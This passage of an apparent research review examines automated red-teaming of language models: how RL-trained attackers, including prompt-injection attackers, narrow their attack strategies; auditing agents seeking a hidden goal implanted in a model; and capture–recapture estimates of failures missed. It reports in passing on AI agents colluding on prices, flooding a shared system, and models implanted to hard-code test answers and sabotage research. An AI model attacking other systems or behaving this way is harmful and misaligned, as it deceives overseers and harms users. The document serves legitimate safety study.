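A falling ADR also doesn't always mean fewer kinds of attack. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of attack families became more even while the attacks within each family became more similar. The sum of squared family shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277, and its reciprocal, one version of the effective number of families, rose from 2.5 to 3.6.

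Tava never changed the reward, so his explanation remains an inference. He also didn't measure whether each update made particular successful attacks more likely. Testing his explanation would require training attackers with a different reward, which other studies have tried.

### Rewarding variety

The simplest remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus for randomness in the first few word fragments of each attack, where the attacker tends to settle on an approach. The mean embedding distance between attacks on the same request rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. When they increased the bonus by 50%, the attacker's output became incoherent. A gentler method kept the randomness steady without reducing success, but the distance stayed at 0.30.

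Bullwinkel and colleagues inspected attacks from the version with the bonus and found more varied settings, such as documentaries and training courses as well as novels. They regard these as the same strategy in different settings. A finer classification might count them separately, and it is hard to say which is right without testing whether a repair for one also stops the others.

*PIPETTE* studies the same problem in attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads. It tested two earlier attackers that had incentives for variety. RL-Hammer can earn rewards for differences in wording or embedding, and PISmith has a randomness bonus that shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough. Both could satisfy these incentives by rewording attacks that worked in the same way.

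To measure this, the researchers had a language model explain how each successful attack worked and built a dictionary of strategies from the explanations. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary accounted for a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on one target and 0.35 on another. PISmith's score stayed flat or drifted down after the second of nine measurements, while the number of successful attacks kept growing.

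A growing collection of attacks can't lose strategies, so any real decline in PISmith's score must come from how the score is calculated. *PIPETTE* suggests that repeated strategies may have dominated the dictionary. Some of the difference between attackers could therefore reflect how often they repeated strategies rather than how many they found.

The paper's own attacker uses a similar dictionary during training. In addition to the ordinary reward for success, it earns

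success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 or 0 and E is how well the current dictionary explains the attack. A new wording of a known strategy earns almost nothing extra, and neither does a novel attack that fails. Researchers rebuild the dictionary regularly and keep the old strategies in it, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by returning to one it had abandoned. Its coverage scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and it broke more of the training tasks than either rival.

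This is the best evidence here that one attacker can pool all its results and still cover many strategies. All three attackers used shared weights, so pooling alone can't explain why two of them stalled. But they also differed in how they sampled attacks and how many they collected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

*PIPETTE* also tested whether a higher success rate makes an attacker more useful for repairing a target. On one target, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Yet after training on PISmith's attacks, the target failed on 47.5% of test tasks under the strongest of three new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of four such comparisons. But each test had only 40 tasks, and the other three differences were one or two tasks each.

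A reward for variety can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained on prompts that each gave a goal, a specific example and a way to disguise the request. In some runs, the researchers added a reward for attacks whose embeddings were unlike those of a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model. In one setting, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new goals, and the successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without the added reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. The researchers weighted the two rewards equally and suspect that further tuning might prevent the collapse.

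Another weakness of their reward is that an attacker could earn it with attacks that are all similar to each other, as long as they are far from the fixed set. *PIPETTE* updates its dictionary during training to avoid this.

Padmakumar and colleagues also found that, among their trained models, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks. Successful attacks from the untrained model were still slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained models. Success and variety may have risen together among the trained models because every prompt supplied a particular example and disguise, whereas Tava left the choice of strategy to the attacker.

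### Training more than one attacker

Another approach is to keep separate sets of weights. Researchers at Korea University describe two techniques in *Diversity Seeking Techniques for Red-Teaming Large Language Models* (2025). One, called Teamplay, trains two attackers at the same time and rewards them for differing. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

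where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two attackers write prompt x. It is 0 if they behave identically and grows as one favours prompts that the other would rarely write. The second technique gives an attacker no reward for prompts it has already discovered. The paper reports that the techniques made existing attackers both more effective and more varied.

The divergence compares probabilities of exact texts, so two attackers could score highly by using different vocabularies for the same trick. Each attacker's reward also depends on what the other is likely to write, so in effect they share information to stay different. Wang and colleagues' four attackers do something similar when they divide a list of attack styles among themselves.

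*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses several attackers in sequence. After each round, the researchers train the target to refuse the attacks found so far, then reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its memory of past attempts. The new attacker inherits nothing directly, but the target's easiest weaknesses should now be harder to exploit. The researchers pool the prompts from all rounds only at the end. The default is five rounds, after which variety stopped increasing.

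Yun and colleagues compared this with the same training method, called GFlowNet, against a target that never changed. Both versions could test the same number of attacks, but the one with resets took about 6% longer to train. They then trained two copies of the target, one on each version's prompts, and attacked each copy with the other version's prompts. Attacks from the version with resets succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version's prompts had fairly high embedding distances but repeatedly fell into a few categories of harm, such as privacy.

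The large difference is good evidence that the whole procedure finds failures the ordinary attacker misses, but it doesn't show whether the resets or the repairs were responsible. A reset attacker is a copy of the same model, so without repairs it might well go back to the same easy weakness. It's also possible that an attacker would abandon its old tricks once they stopped working, even without resets. Tava's learning target only delayed narrowing, but its updates were small, and the attacker kept its weights throughout.

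If a red team repairs the target during the search, later attackers are searching a modified target, so the team also has to retest those attackers' findings on the original before reporting them.

### Pooling and reward remain entangled

None of these studies compares one attacker trained on all the results with several attackers trained separately on the same total budget. Tava pooled all the results and rewarded only success. *PIPETTE* changed the reward but kept the pooling. Yun and colleagues separated the attackers but also changed the target from one attacker to the next.

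The three runs in Tava's first study come closest to separate attackers, because they shared no weights or results. Each narrowed by about the same amount, so keeping attackers apart doesn't stop each one from narrowing. Fictional and hypothetical framing was the largest family in all three, but it made up a much larger share of the first run than of the third. The combined findings might therefore be more varied than any single run's, but ADR can't measure this because it compares attacks only within a run. Each run also had a full budget, so any added variety could come from the larger total budget.

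A direct test would vary both pooling and the reward. Some teams would train one attacker on pooled results, and others would train four separate attackers. Half the teams of each kind would reward only success, and the other half would also reward new strategies. If four separate attackers rewarded only for success together found more failure families than one pooled attacker with the same reward, pooling would be partly responsible for the narrow search. If they found about the same number, and rewarding new strategies widened the search in both kinds of team, the reward would be the better thing to change.

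The test would also have to distinguish breadth from slow learning. Dividing Tava's 24 updates among four attackers would give each only six. All three of his runs still had an ADR of at least 0.75 after eight updates, so the four attackers would probably look varied simply because they had barely trained. Researchers would need to compare the teams both at the same total number of attacks and at similar success rates, then count the failure families that each team found as a whole.

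## What has been observed in vulnerability hunts and model audits

No experiment has yet compared attackers that share findings with attackers that work separately on equal budgets, but several groups have run large searches for real or planted flaws and reported how much the findings overlapped. Most of these searches were run for purposes other than testing the effect of sharing, so they often changed several things at once. Some have a list of known flaws to check the findings against, which an ordinary red team lacks.

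### The 45-agent hunt

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on two ways of using its model Claude Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the standard method, each agent works alone on code that the researchers assign to it. In the other, 45 agents shared a prompt, a list of 15 projects and a forum, and decided for themselves where to look. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each vulnerability was valid and new.

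| | Agents with a forum | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core code |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Found only by this method | 254 | 9 |

The agents with a forum seem three times as efficient as the separate agents, but much of the difference may come from where each group could search. About half of the vulnerabilities the forum agents found were outside the core code, where the separate agents were not instructed to search. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

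The budgets also differed. The agents with a forum found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens they had probably found about 64, with perhaps 32 in the core code, compared with 21 for the separate agents. The agents with a forum eventually found about 120 vulnerabilities in the core code that the separate agents had missed, so the separate agents had not exhausted it. But it is unclear how many of these the separate agents would have found with more tokens.

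Scope, budget and sharing all changed together, so the hunt can't be used to isolate the forum's effect. Isolating it would require a third team of 45 agents with the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum. That team might do just as well, or it might do much worse because 45 copies of one model with one prompt could all start with the same files. Assigning different code to each agent prevents this overlap, and a forum can too if agents see what others are working on. The forum may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents divide the work themselves.

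The agents with a forum found 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found. Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary because they had only those 12 in common, but the overlap could not have been larger than 21. Running the separate agents as well added nine vulnerabilities and used 6.5 million tokens. At their constant rate, the agents with a forum would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens. The nine might still justify the extra tokens if they are of kinds that the larger team with a forum overlooked, but Anthropic doesn't report the kinds.

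The agents with a forum built their own tools and came to specialise in particular types of vulnerability instead of all copying the first success. This would narrow each agent's search but widen the team's. An agent with a good tool for one type of vulnerability has a reason to keep using it. If repeats earn nothing, the others have a reason to look for something else, and the rule that a vulnerability had to be new may have created that incentive.

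That explanation is a guess, since Anthropic doesn't say how many types the 266 vulnerabilities fell into or how evenly they were spread. The separate agents might also have specialised if they had run for as long and been free to move around. The team concentrated on places where it expected vulnerabilities to be easy to find, so it may have missed harder ones. Agents can also use a forum to copy each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a different incident in which agents used exploits that others had posted on a message board.

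### Copies of one model act alike

The 45 agents had good reason to coordinate, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. For example, 18 of 30 agents building a game gave their first code branch the same name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, each agent had to create something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have used their messages to choose different projects, but didn't, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

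Agents also acted alike when they managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They all flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Adding branches may therefore add less variety than a red team expects. If each branch has a 60% chance of opening with the same attack, then on average 12 of 20 branches will do so, or 24 of 40. Running more branches still increases the number that start elsewhere, but most of the added branches repeat the same opening attack.

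Anthropic suggests a central forum as one possible remedy because agents could use it to agree on how to divide resources, though it says this depends on their prompts and the model's willingness to cooperate. Sharing could therefore reduce a kind of narrowing that persists when agents work in isolation. However, the one study that removed the forum from teams of AI researchers didn't report how this affected variety.

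Removing the forum may not isolate agents either. In a pricing game, Anthropic's agents started colluding almost immediately when they had a private channel. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Branches that attack the same running system could influence one another similarly, for example if one branch changes a file that another reads. A fair test of isolation would need a separate copy of the target for each branch.

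### Facts that only one member knows

Even when agents communicate, the group may ignore what only one of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

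A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%, over 400 trials per model. The errors therefore came from how the agents exchanged information. Anthropic compares this failure to human groups, in which people don't mention what only they know or don't press the point once others agree.

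A red team can keep all its findings in a log without voting on them, but it still has to decide what to investigate next. If one branch finds an unusual failure while the other nineteen are discussing a familiar one, the unusual failure may get no follow-up. It would still be in the log, but the team would never learn how many related failures there were.

Trusting lone reports more would create a different problem, since some of them are false. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could identify the unreliable source by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Retesting lone findings would help a red team with both problems by giving the team reason to follow up the true ones and drop the false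 ones.

### Auditors that combine their reports afterwards

Branches can also work alone and pool their results at the end. In July 2025, Anthropic tested this with agents that audit language models. The target was a model that researchers had trained to have a goal and keep it secret. An investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Under realistic conditions, a single investigator discovered the goal in 13% of runs. One of its main weaknesses was fixating on early hypotheses.

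The researchers then ran many investigators in parallel and added an outer loop, in which another agent worked from the investigators' combined findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Boyer (2025) notes in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that the outer agent began with ten randomly chosen reports and that each investigation took three to eight hours.

Anthropic also published the log of one successful investigation in which an early hypothesis persisted. By turn 30, the investigator had decided that the model's training rewarded commercial bias. It corrected this only at turn 132, after searching the training data and finding a fictional research study that described the model's odd habits. The investigation continued for almost 650 more turns and ended with a list of 139 behaviors. According to Boyer, researchers had implanted 53, so at least 86 entries must be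 repeats, side effects or mistakes.

If ten such investigators had shared a forum from the beginning, one could have posted the commercial bias hypothesis about a hundred turns before it was corrected, and the others might have spent those turns looking for evidence to support it. When investigators share their reports only at the end, each reaches an explanation without seeing the others. One investigator's early mistake then can't influence the other nine, and an outer agent can compare their explanations.

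Waiting to share findings has a drawback, though. Some investigators may never have searched the right part of the data, and the one that found the fictional study could have told them about it straight away. Anthropic didn't test investigators that communicated while working, so the experiment shows that pooling many finished investigations beats relying on one, but not that it beats sharing throughout.

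A simple calculation shows how much the outer agent leaves unused. If each investigation succeeds with a probability of 0.13, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

If the outer agent starts with ten reports, at least one should be correct about 75% of the time, yet the agent finds the answer only 42% of the time. In at least a third of all cases, it apparently had a correct report and still got the answer wrong. If someone could always recognise a correct report, four investigations would do about as well as the whole system.

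Recognising a correct report is hard because only 1.3 of the ten are correct on average, so a majority vote would almost always fail. The outer agent has to accept an explanation that perhaps one investigator in ten supports. Most of the groups of four failed at a similar task.

These figures come from one target with one main cause to discover, so they measure success at finding the best explanation rather than every failure. Anthropic also used this target while developing the agent, so performance on other targets could be lower.

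A third kind of agent in the 2025 report comes closer to a broad search. It red-teams a model through hundreds of separate conversations in parallel, and it uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviors. According to Boyer's notes, the system tried each of 255 different starting instructions twice and kept the 60 most worrying conversations. The conversations didn't influence one another, so the variety came from the instructions. Each target had only one implanted behavior. If a target had several, whichever looked most alarming could fill the final selection, narrowing the findings even though the searches were separate.

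Running the agent again separately doesn't help with a failure it has almost no chance of finding. According to Boyer, the investigator had 50 runs on each of the ten models and still failed to identify two of the behaviors: cheating on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, and deliberately doing poor research. Different tools or a different model might help more than another 50 runs.

Researchers could now fairly easily compare sharing findings during an audit with pooling them at the end, because *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviors and an auditing agent whose tools they can change.

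### Overlap between repeated runs

Security testing provides more data on how much searches overlap when they don't share findings. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of agent software and language model on three applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. Each combination attacked each application three times, always starting with a fresh copy and no memory of earlier runs.

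For one combination, Strix (an agent system) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, pooling three runs nearly doubled the share of known vulnerabilities that a single run found on average. The share would have stayed the same if all three runs had found the same vulnerabilities, and tripled if they had found entirely different ones. So restarting the same model can be enough to produce quite varied searches.

The same model did worse in another agent system, PentAGI. False findings accumulated over the three runs, and the combined score, which favored precision, fell below the average score for a single run. The software around a model therefore affects how useful repeated runs are. Some of the apparent false findings could be real vulnerabilities missing from the list, although security researchers had built that list over several rounds of testing.

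Conde and colleagues recommend also testing runs that remember earlier ones, but they didn't test any themselves. Memory might stop later runs from repeating known findings, but it might equally lead them back to the same parts of the application and remove the variety that made repeated runs worthwhile.

### Overlap between different systems

Using different models should reduce overlap further, but perhaps by less than expected. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested six agent systems, each with its own model, on 132 business-logic flaws. In these flaws, software breaks its own rules, for example by letting an ordinary user create an access token for an administrator. Each system tried each flaw once with the source code and once without it.

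The six systems found 63 of the flaws between them. Of these, 20 were found by only one system and 43 by two or more, including two that all six found.

With the source code, the six systems together found 58 flaws, while the best one found 35 by itself. That is a useful gain, but much less than chance would give. If each system's successes had fallen at random among the 132 flaws, the expected total would have been

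132 × (1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)) ≈ 93,

where pᵢ is the success rate of system i. The systems found 58 because they kept finding the same ones. Since they never communicated, the overlap must come from differences in how hard the flaws are and from similarities between the systems. Heavy overlap between a red team's branches is therefore weak evidence that sharing caused it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2 found 25 of the same flaws, the most of any pair, even though they come from different developers. Choosing models from different companies evidently doesn't guarantee different findings.

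Luck also affects these counts. Yang and colleagues repeated ten successful attempts and ten failed ones. Five of the successes became failures, and all ten failures remained failures. They had deliberately included the five reversals, so these numbers don't give a general rate, but they show that a system can miss a flaw it is able to find. Other systems may be able to find some of the 20 flaws that only one system found, but happened to fail on their only attempt.

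In the same study, no system succeeded in any of the 12 attempts on one flaw, although the necessary facts repeatedly appeared in the agents' work. If different branches hold different facts, a shared record could help by combining them. But agents often had the facts and failed to combine them into a test, and sending them more facts probably wouldn't fix that.

Mixing models also helped substantially in a different kind of audit. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for errors in tests used to evaluate AI agents. The best model identified 13 of 24 known problems, and the five together identified 20, with each finding something the others missed. But five models also make five attempts, so a fair comparison would give the best model five attempts too. Conde and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that this alone could close part of the gap.

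### People using the same model

The clearest case of a shared model making separate searches more alike involves human testers. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of a computer network. They paired testers with similar experience and let one member of each pair use an AI coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone worked separately.

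| | With the language model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per tester | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| All findings, including repeats | About 306 | About 112 |
| Distinct findings | 104 | 62 |
| Average number of testers per distinct finding | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Distinct findings made only by this group | 58 | 16 |

Testers with the model made 2.7 times as many findings as unaided testers, but only 1.7 times as many distinct ones. Some extra repetition is normal in a larger set, so these totals don't prove that the model narrowed the search. The two groups had 46 distinct findings in common. Another 16 came only from unaided testers. Ten of these were high severity and one was critical, so replacing all the unaided testers with people using the model would have meant missing serious problems.

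The model also ran by itself in the same environment and made 22 findings. The study's catalogue has 128 distinct findings, 120 of which came from the 40 people. The model therefore made eight findings by itself that none of the people made, with or without its help.

The routes into the network show convergence more directly. Thirteen testers using the model got from the outer servers into the internal network, 12 of them through the same web application. Only three unaided testers got inside, but two of them used the network gateway. Only one tester using the model tried the gateway, after telling the model to do so. When that failed, the model went in through the web application.

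Three unaided successes are too few to compare how varied the two groups' routes were. But the testers with the model had no forum where they could copy one another, so Yu and colleagues reasonably link the repeated route to the shared model. However, the web application may just have been the easiest way in.

In 31% of the 1,131 human interventions that Yu and colleagues analysed, the model then switched to a different line of attack. These switches didn't necessarily make the group's work more varied. One tester moved the model away from an application where it had stalled and toward the one that 12 of the 13 testers used to get inside. When the model ran by itself, it stayed with the first application and never reached the internal network. The tester's intervention made the attack more successful but also more similar to the other testers' attacks.

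## Estimating what was missed when branches have shared

Overlap between searches can help a red team estimate how many failures it has missed. The more often two separate branches find the same failures, the fewer others probably remain within their reach. Ecologists and software testers use formulas based on this reasoning, but these assume that the searches don't influence one another. When branches copy each other's findings, a search can look nearly finished after finding less than half of the failures.

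### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. An ecologist marks the animals from the first round, releases them, and checks what share of the second catch has marks. In a red team, each branch is like a round of trapping. If two branches find n₁ and n₂ distinct failures, with m in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

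N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose a target has 200 distinct failures and two independent branches find 60 each, with 18 in common. The second branch found 18 of the first branch's 60 failures, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any failure, it found about 30% of all of them, so we can estimate the total as 60 / 0.30, or 200.

If the branches share findings and copying raises the overlap to 40, the estimated total falls to 90. The branches have found 80 different failures between them, so the search looks 89% complete when it is actually 40% complete.

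Giving the branches separate areas to search raises the estimate instead. If the areas overlap only slightly and the branches have six failures in common, the estimate rises to 600.

| | Failures in common | Different failures found | Estimated total | Apparent coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate areas | 6 | 114 | 600 | 19% | 57% |
| Independent branches | 18 | 102 | 200 | 51% | 51% |
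| Copying | 40 | 80 | 90 | 89% | 40% |

With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids this, but here it would give an estimate of 3,720. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a case of too little overlap. An earlier study had collected the citations in a mathematical text in two ways, by label and by name. Only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, partly because an author who has used one form doesn't need the other. The formula therefore underestimated how complete the collection was.

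The estimate of the total number of failures will be too low if branches copy each other's findings and too high if they avoid failures already found. A log that steers branches away from each other's findings may broaden the search and still make the overlap useless for estimating the total.

The estimate can also be too low when branches are independent, if some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose 50 of the 200 failures are easy, and each branch has a 90% chance of finding each one, compared with 10% for each of the other 150. Each branch still finds 60 on average, but both branches find about 42 of the same failures, so the estimate is 86, even lower than with copying.

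Software engineers have used capture–recapture since at least 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same code, treating each inspector's list of defects as a capture. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports that the method is known to fail in that field when the lists depend on one another.

Theodoro measured how large an error dependence can cause, using logs of AI agents' actions instead of lists of defects. The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions while an outage interrupted two logs at once, then estimated how many actions had taken place. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions. With those two logs alone, the estimate was 54 actions too low on average, and its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically only 3.6 actions wide, so a reader could not have told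 from the output that the estimate was wrong.

A third source, the state in which the agents had left the system, didn't depend on the outage. Comparing it with the two logs combined produced intervals that contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting all of them as misses would make it 269 of 300.)

Capture–recapture also requires the red team to recognise when two branches have found the same failure. If it treats two different failures as one, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Splitting one failure into two has the opposite effect. A false finding that only one branch reports also raises the estimate, because it adds to that branch's list but not to the overlap. If a quarter of one branch's findings are of this kind, the estimate is a third too high.

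### Good–Turing and Chao1

Two other estimators need only one set of findings, as long as it includes repeats. They use the number of families with exactly one finding, f₁, and the number with exactly two, f₂. If many families still have only one finding, the search has probably missed others that are about as rare.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

M̂ = f₁ / n,

where n is the number of findings. The missing mass is the probability that the next finding belongs to a family the search has not seen. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, defines it for independent draws from a fixed distribution and shows that the typical error is then at most about 0.78/√n, ignoring smaller terms. For 100 findings, that is about eight percentage points.

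Chao1 estimates the number of families. With S families found so far, it is

Ŝ = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂).

The method also assumes independent draws and an unchanging search. Even when these assumptions hold, it gives only a lower bound, because a search can miss any number of very rare families without any sign of them in its counts.

The two estimators can give very different impressions of the same search. In the lopsided run with 91 findings in one family and one in each of nine others, Good–Turing puts the missing mass at only 9%. Since f₂ is zero, Chao1 needs a modified formula, S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), which gives 46 families, compared with the ten found. So the next finding will probably come from a family already found, even though most families may still be unfound. The estimate of 46 would fall to 22 if three of the nine single findings were mistakes by the judge.

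Sharing distorts both estimators by turning rare findings into common ones. Suppose a search has 100 findings in 40 families, with 20 families seen once and 10 seen twice. Other branches then read the findings from 15 of the 20 families seen once and reproduce each finding twice.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 100 | 130 |
| Families found | 40 | 40 |
| Families seen once | 20 | 5 |
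| Families seen twice | 10 | 10 |
| Good–Turing missing mass | 20% | 3.8% |
| Chao1 total | 59.8 | 41.2 |
| Apparent coverage | 67% | 97% |

The copies revealed nothing new about the target, yet they raised the apparent coverage by 30 points.

The estimators depend on how often each family turned up, so removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. If every family appears once in the log, Good–Turing gives a missing mass of 100%, however thorough the search was. A rule that branches may report only new failures creates the same problem. A red team has to keep independent repeats and leave out copies, so it needs to be able to tell them apart.

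### Searches that change as they learn

Software testers have more experience with these estimators than red teams do. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of inputs. Each input counts as a captured animal, and the path it takes through the code counts as the animal's species.

In one example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million, and the Chao1 estimate of coverage, the share of all paths already found, was 77.6%. After 24 hours, estimated coverage was about 98%, which implies a total of roughly 5,200 paths. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the one-day estimate was useful but too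 low.

An earlier estimate was much further off. Just before six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. AFL then quickly found many more, and the estimated coverage dropped steeply.

AFL keeps inputs that reach new paths and makes altered copies of them, so each discovery can make related discoveries more likely. Böhme calls the resulting estimation error adaptive bias. A fuzzer can choose some inputs more often than others without causing this error, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. Böhme argues that AFL's bias fades during a long run, because the fuzzer eventually spends hours altering the same inputs without finding anything new.

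In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from its results. A tester who relied on these estimators might stop the search when it needed to run orders of magnitude longer. The paper introduced two new classes of estimators to address this adaptive bias.

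Those corrections may not work for a red team that shares findings. In fuzzing, feedback mainly makes undiscovered behavior easier to reach. Sharing can do that too, for example when one branch posts a tool that others use to find new weaknesses. But it can also draw branches back to weaknesses they already know. Good–Turing would then give a low estimate of the chance that the next failure found is new, and that estimate might be correct for those branches. We couldn't tell from the counts alone whether the target has few failures left or the branches keep finding the same ones.

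Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, describe a planned experiment that a red team could imitate. They define adaptive bias after n inputs as

Γ(n) = [S_G(n + 1) − S_G(n)] − [S_B(n + 1) − S_B(n)],

where S_G is the number of program elements found with feedback and S_B the number found without it. Both fuzzers start from the same inputs. The plan also includes artificial programs in which every element is reachable, so that researchers can check the estimates against a known total. For red-teaming, the equivalent would be to run branches with and without sharing on a target with planted failures.

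The experiment will also test a proposed rule for when to trust the estimates, which is to wait until the number of elements seen once equals the number seen twice. Sharing could satisfy this rule too early. In the invented search, where 20 families were seen once and ten were seen twice, copying five of the single findings once each would make both counts 15.

Good–Turing can also fail when a single test reveals several things at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth run of a program takes a long, rarely used path. The number of program elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good–Turing estimates an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Only three of the 100 do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's typical error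 was a fifth of Good–Turing's. It also reduced the error for fuzzers that learn from feedback, although its theory assumes a fixed search.

A red team could use the same method and count each whole branch as one draw, since each attempt within a branch may depend on the ones before it. The four invented branches that worked alone found eight of the ten families, A to J. Three of the four found at least one family that no other branch found, which suggests a 75% chance that a fifth separate branch would find a new one. Five families appeared in only one branch each and three appeared in two, so Chao1 gives a total of about 11. That is close to the true total of ten, but mostly by luck, since there were only four draws.

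*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses f₁/n to bound the chance that a later user will encounter an unknown defect. Each draw is a user who encounters a defect during testing. The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of samples.

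This approach avoids adaptive bias only because users don't choose their actions to find defects. Attackers do, and they may look for exactly the kind of failure that almost no ordinary user would encounter. The bound could help a developer estimate the risk from ordinary use, but it doesn't measure how much a red team has missed.

### An estimate for the 45-agent hunt

Anthropic's vulnerability hunt provides real numbers for a capture–recapture calculation. The 45 agents with a forum found about 133 vulnerabilities in the core code, roughly half of their total. The separate agents found 21, and the two groups had 12 in common, so the estimate for the core code is

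133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 230.

Together the groups found about 142 of these, or roughly 60%.

Sharing among the 45 agents doesn't by itself invalidate this calculation, because together they count as one capture. The calculation does assume that the two groups searched independently of each other, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. Both ran on the same model, so both probably found the vulnerabilities that are easy for this model to find, which would make 230 too low. But the separate agents searched assigned locations, while the agents that shared went wherever they expected easy finds. If the groups mostly looked in different places, 230 would be too high.

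Even if every assumption held, an overlap of 12 is so small that a standard 95% interval would run from about 150 to 300. The figure of 133 is also approximate. The calculation illustrates the method, but it isn't evidence of how many vulnerabilities the projects contain.

The rate of discovery is a rough check. If the agents with a forum had found 133 of 230 equally findable vulnerabilities, their rate in the core code should have fallen by more than half. Anthropic reports a roughly constant rate overall, which hints that the total is larger than 230. However, that rate includes code outside the core, and the agents may have become faster as they built better tools.

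### Sealed branches, early counts and records

The most direct safeguard is to seal some branches so that they never receive findings from the others. Their results go to the researchers but stay out of the shared log during the run. The sharing branches together then count as one capture and the sealed branches as the other, much as Theodoro combined the two dependent logs and compared them with a third source.

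In the example with 200 failures, two branches that copied each other found 80, which appeared to be 89% of the total. Suppose a sealed branch finds 60 failures, 24 of which the first two had already found. The estimated total is then 80 × 60 / 24 = 200, which is correct. More simply, the sharing branches had found 24 of the sealed branch's 60 failures, so their coverage is about 40%.

Sealing a branch takes extra effort, because the branch rediscovers known failures and can't build on other branches' progress. A very small sealed group takes less effort but gives an imprecise estimate. The margin of error on the 40% is about 12 points with 60 findings and about 30 with ten. The effort isn't all wasted, though, since 36 of the sealed branch's 60 findings in this example are new to the team.

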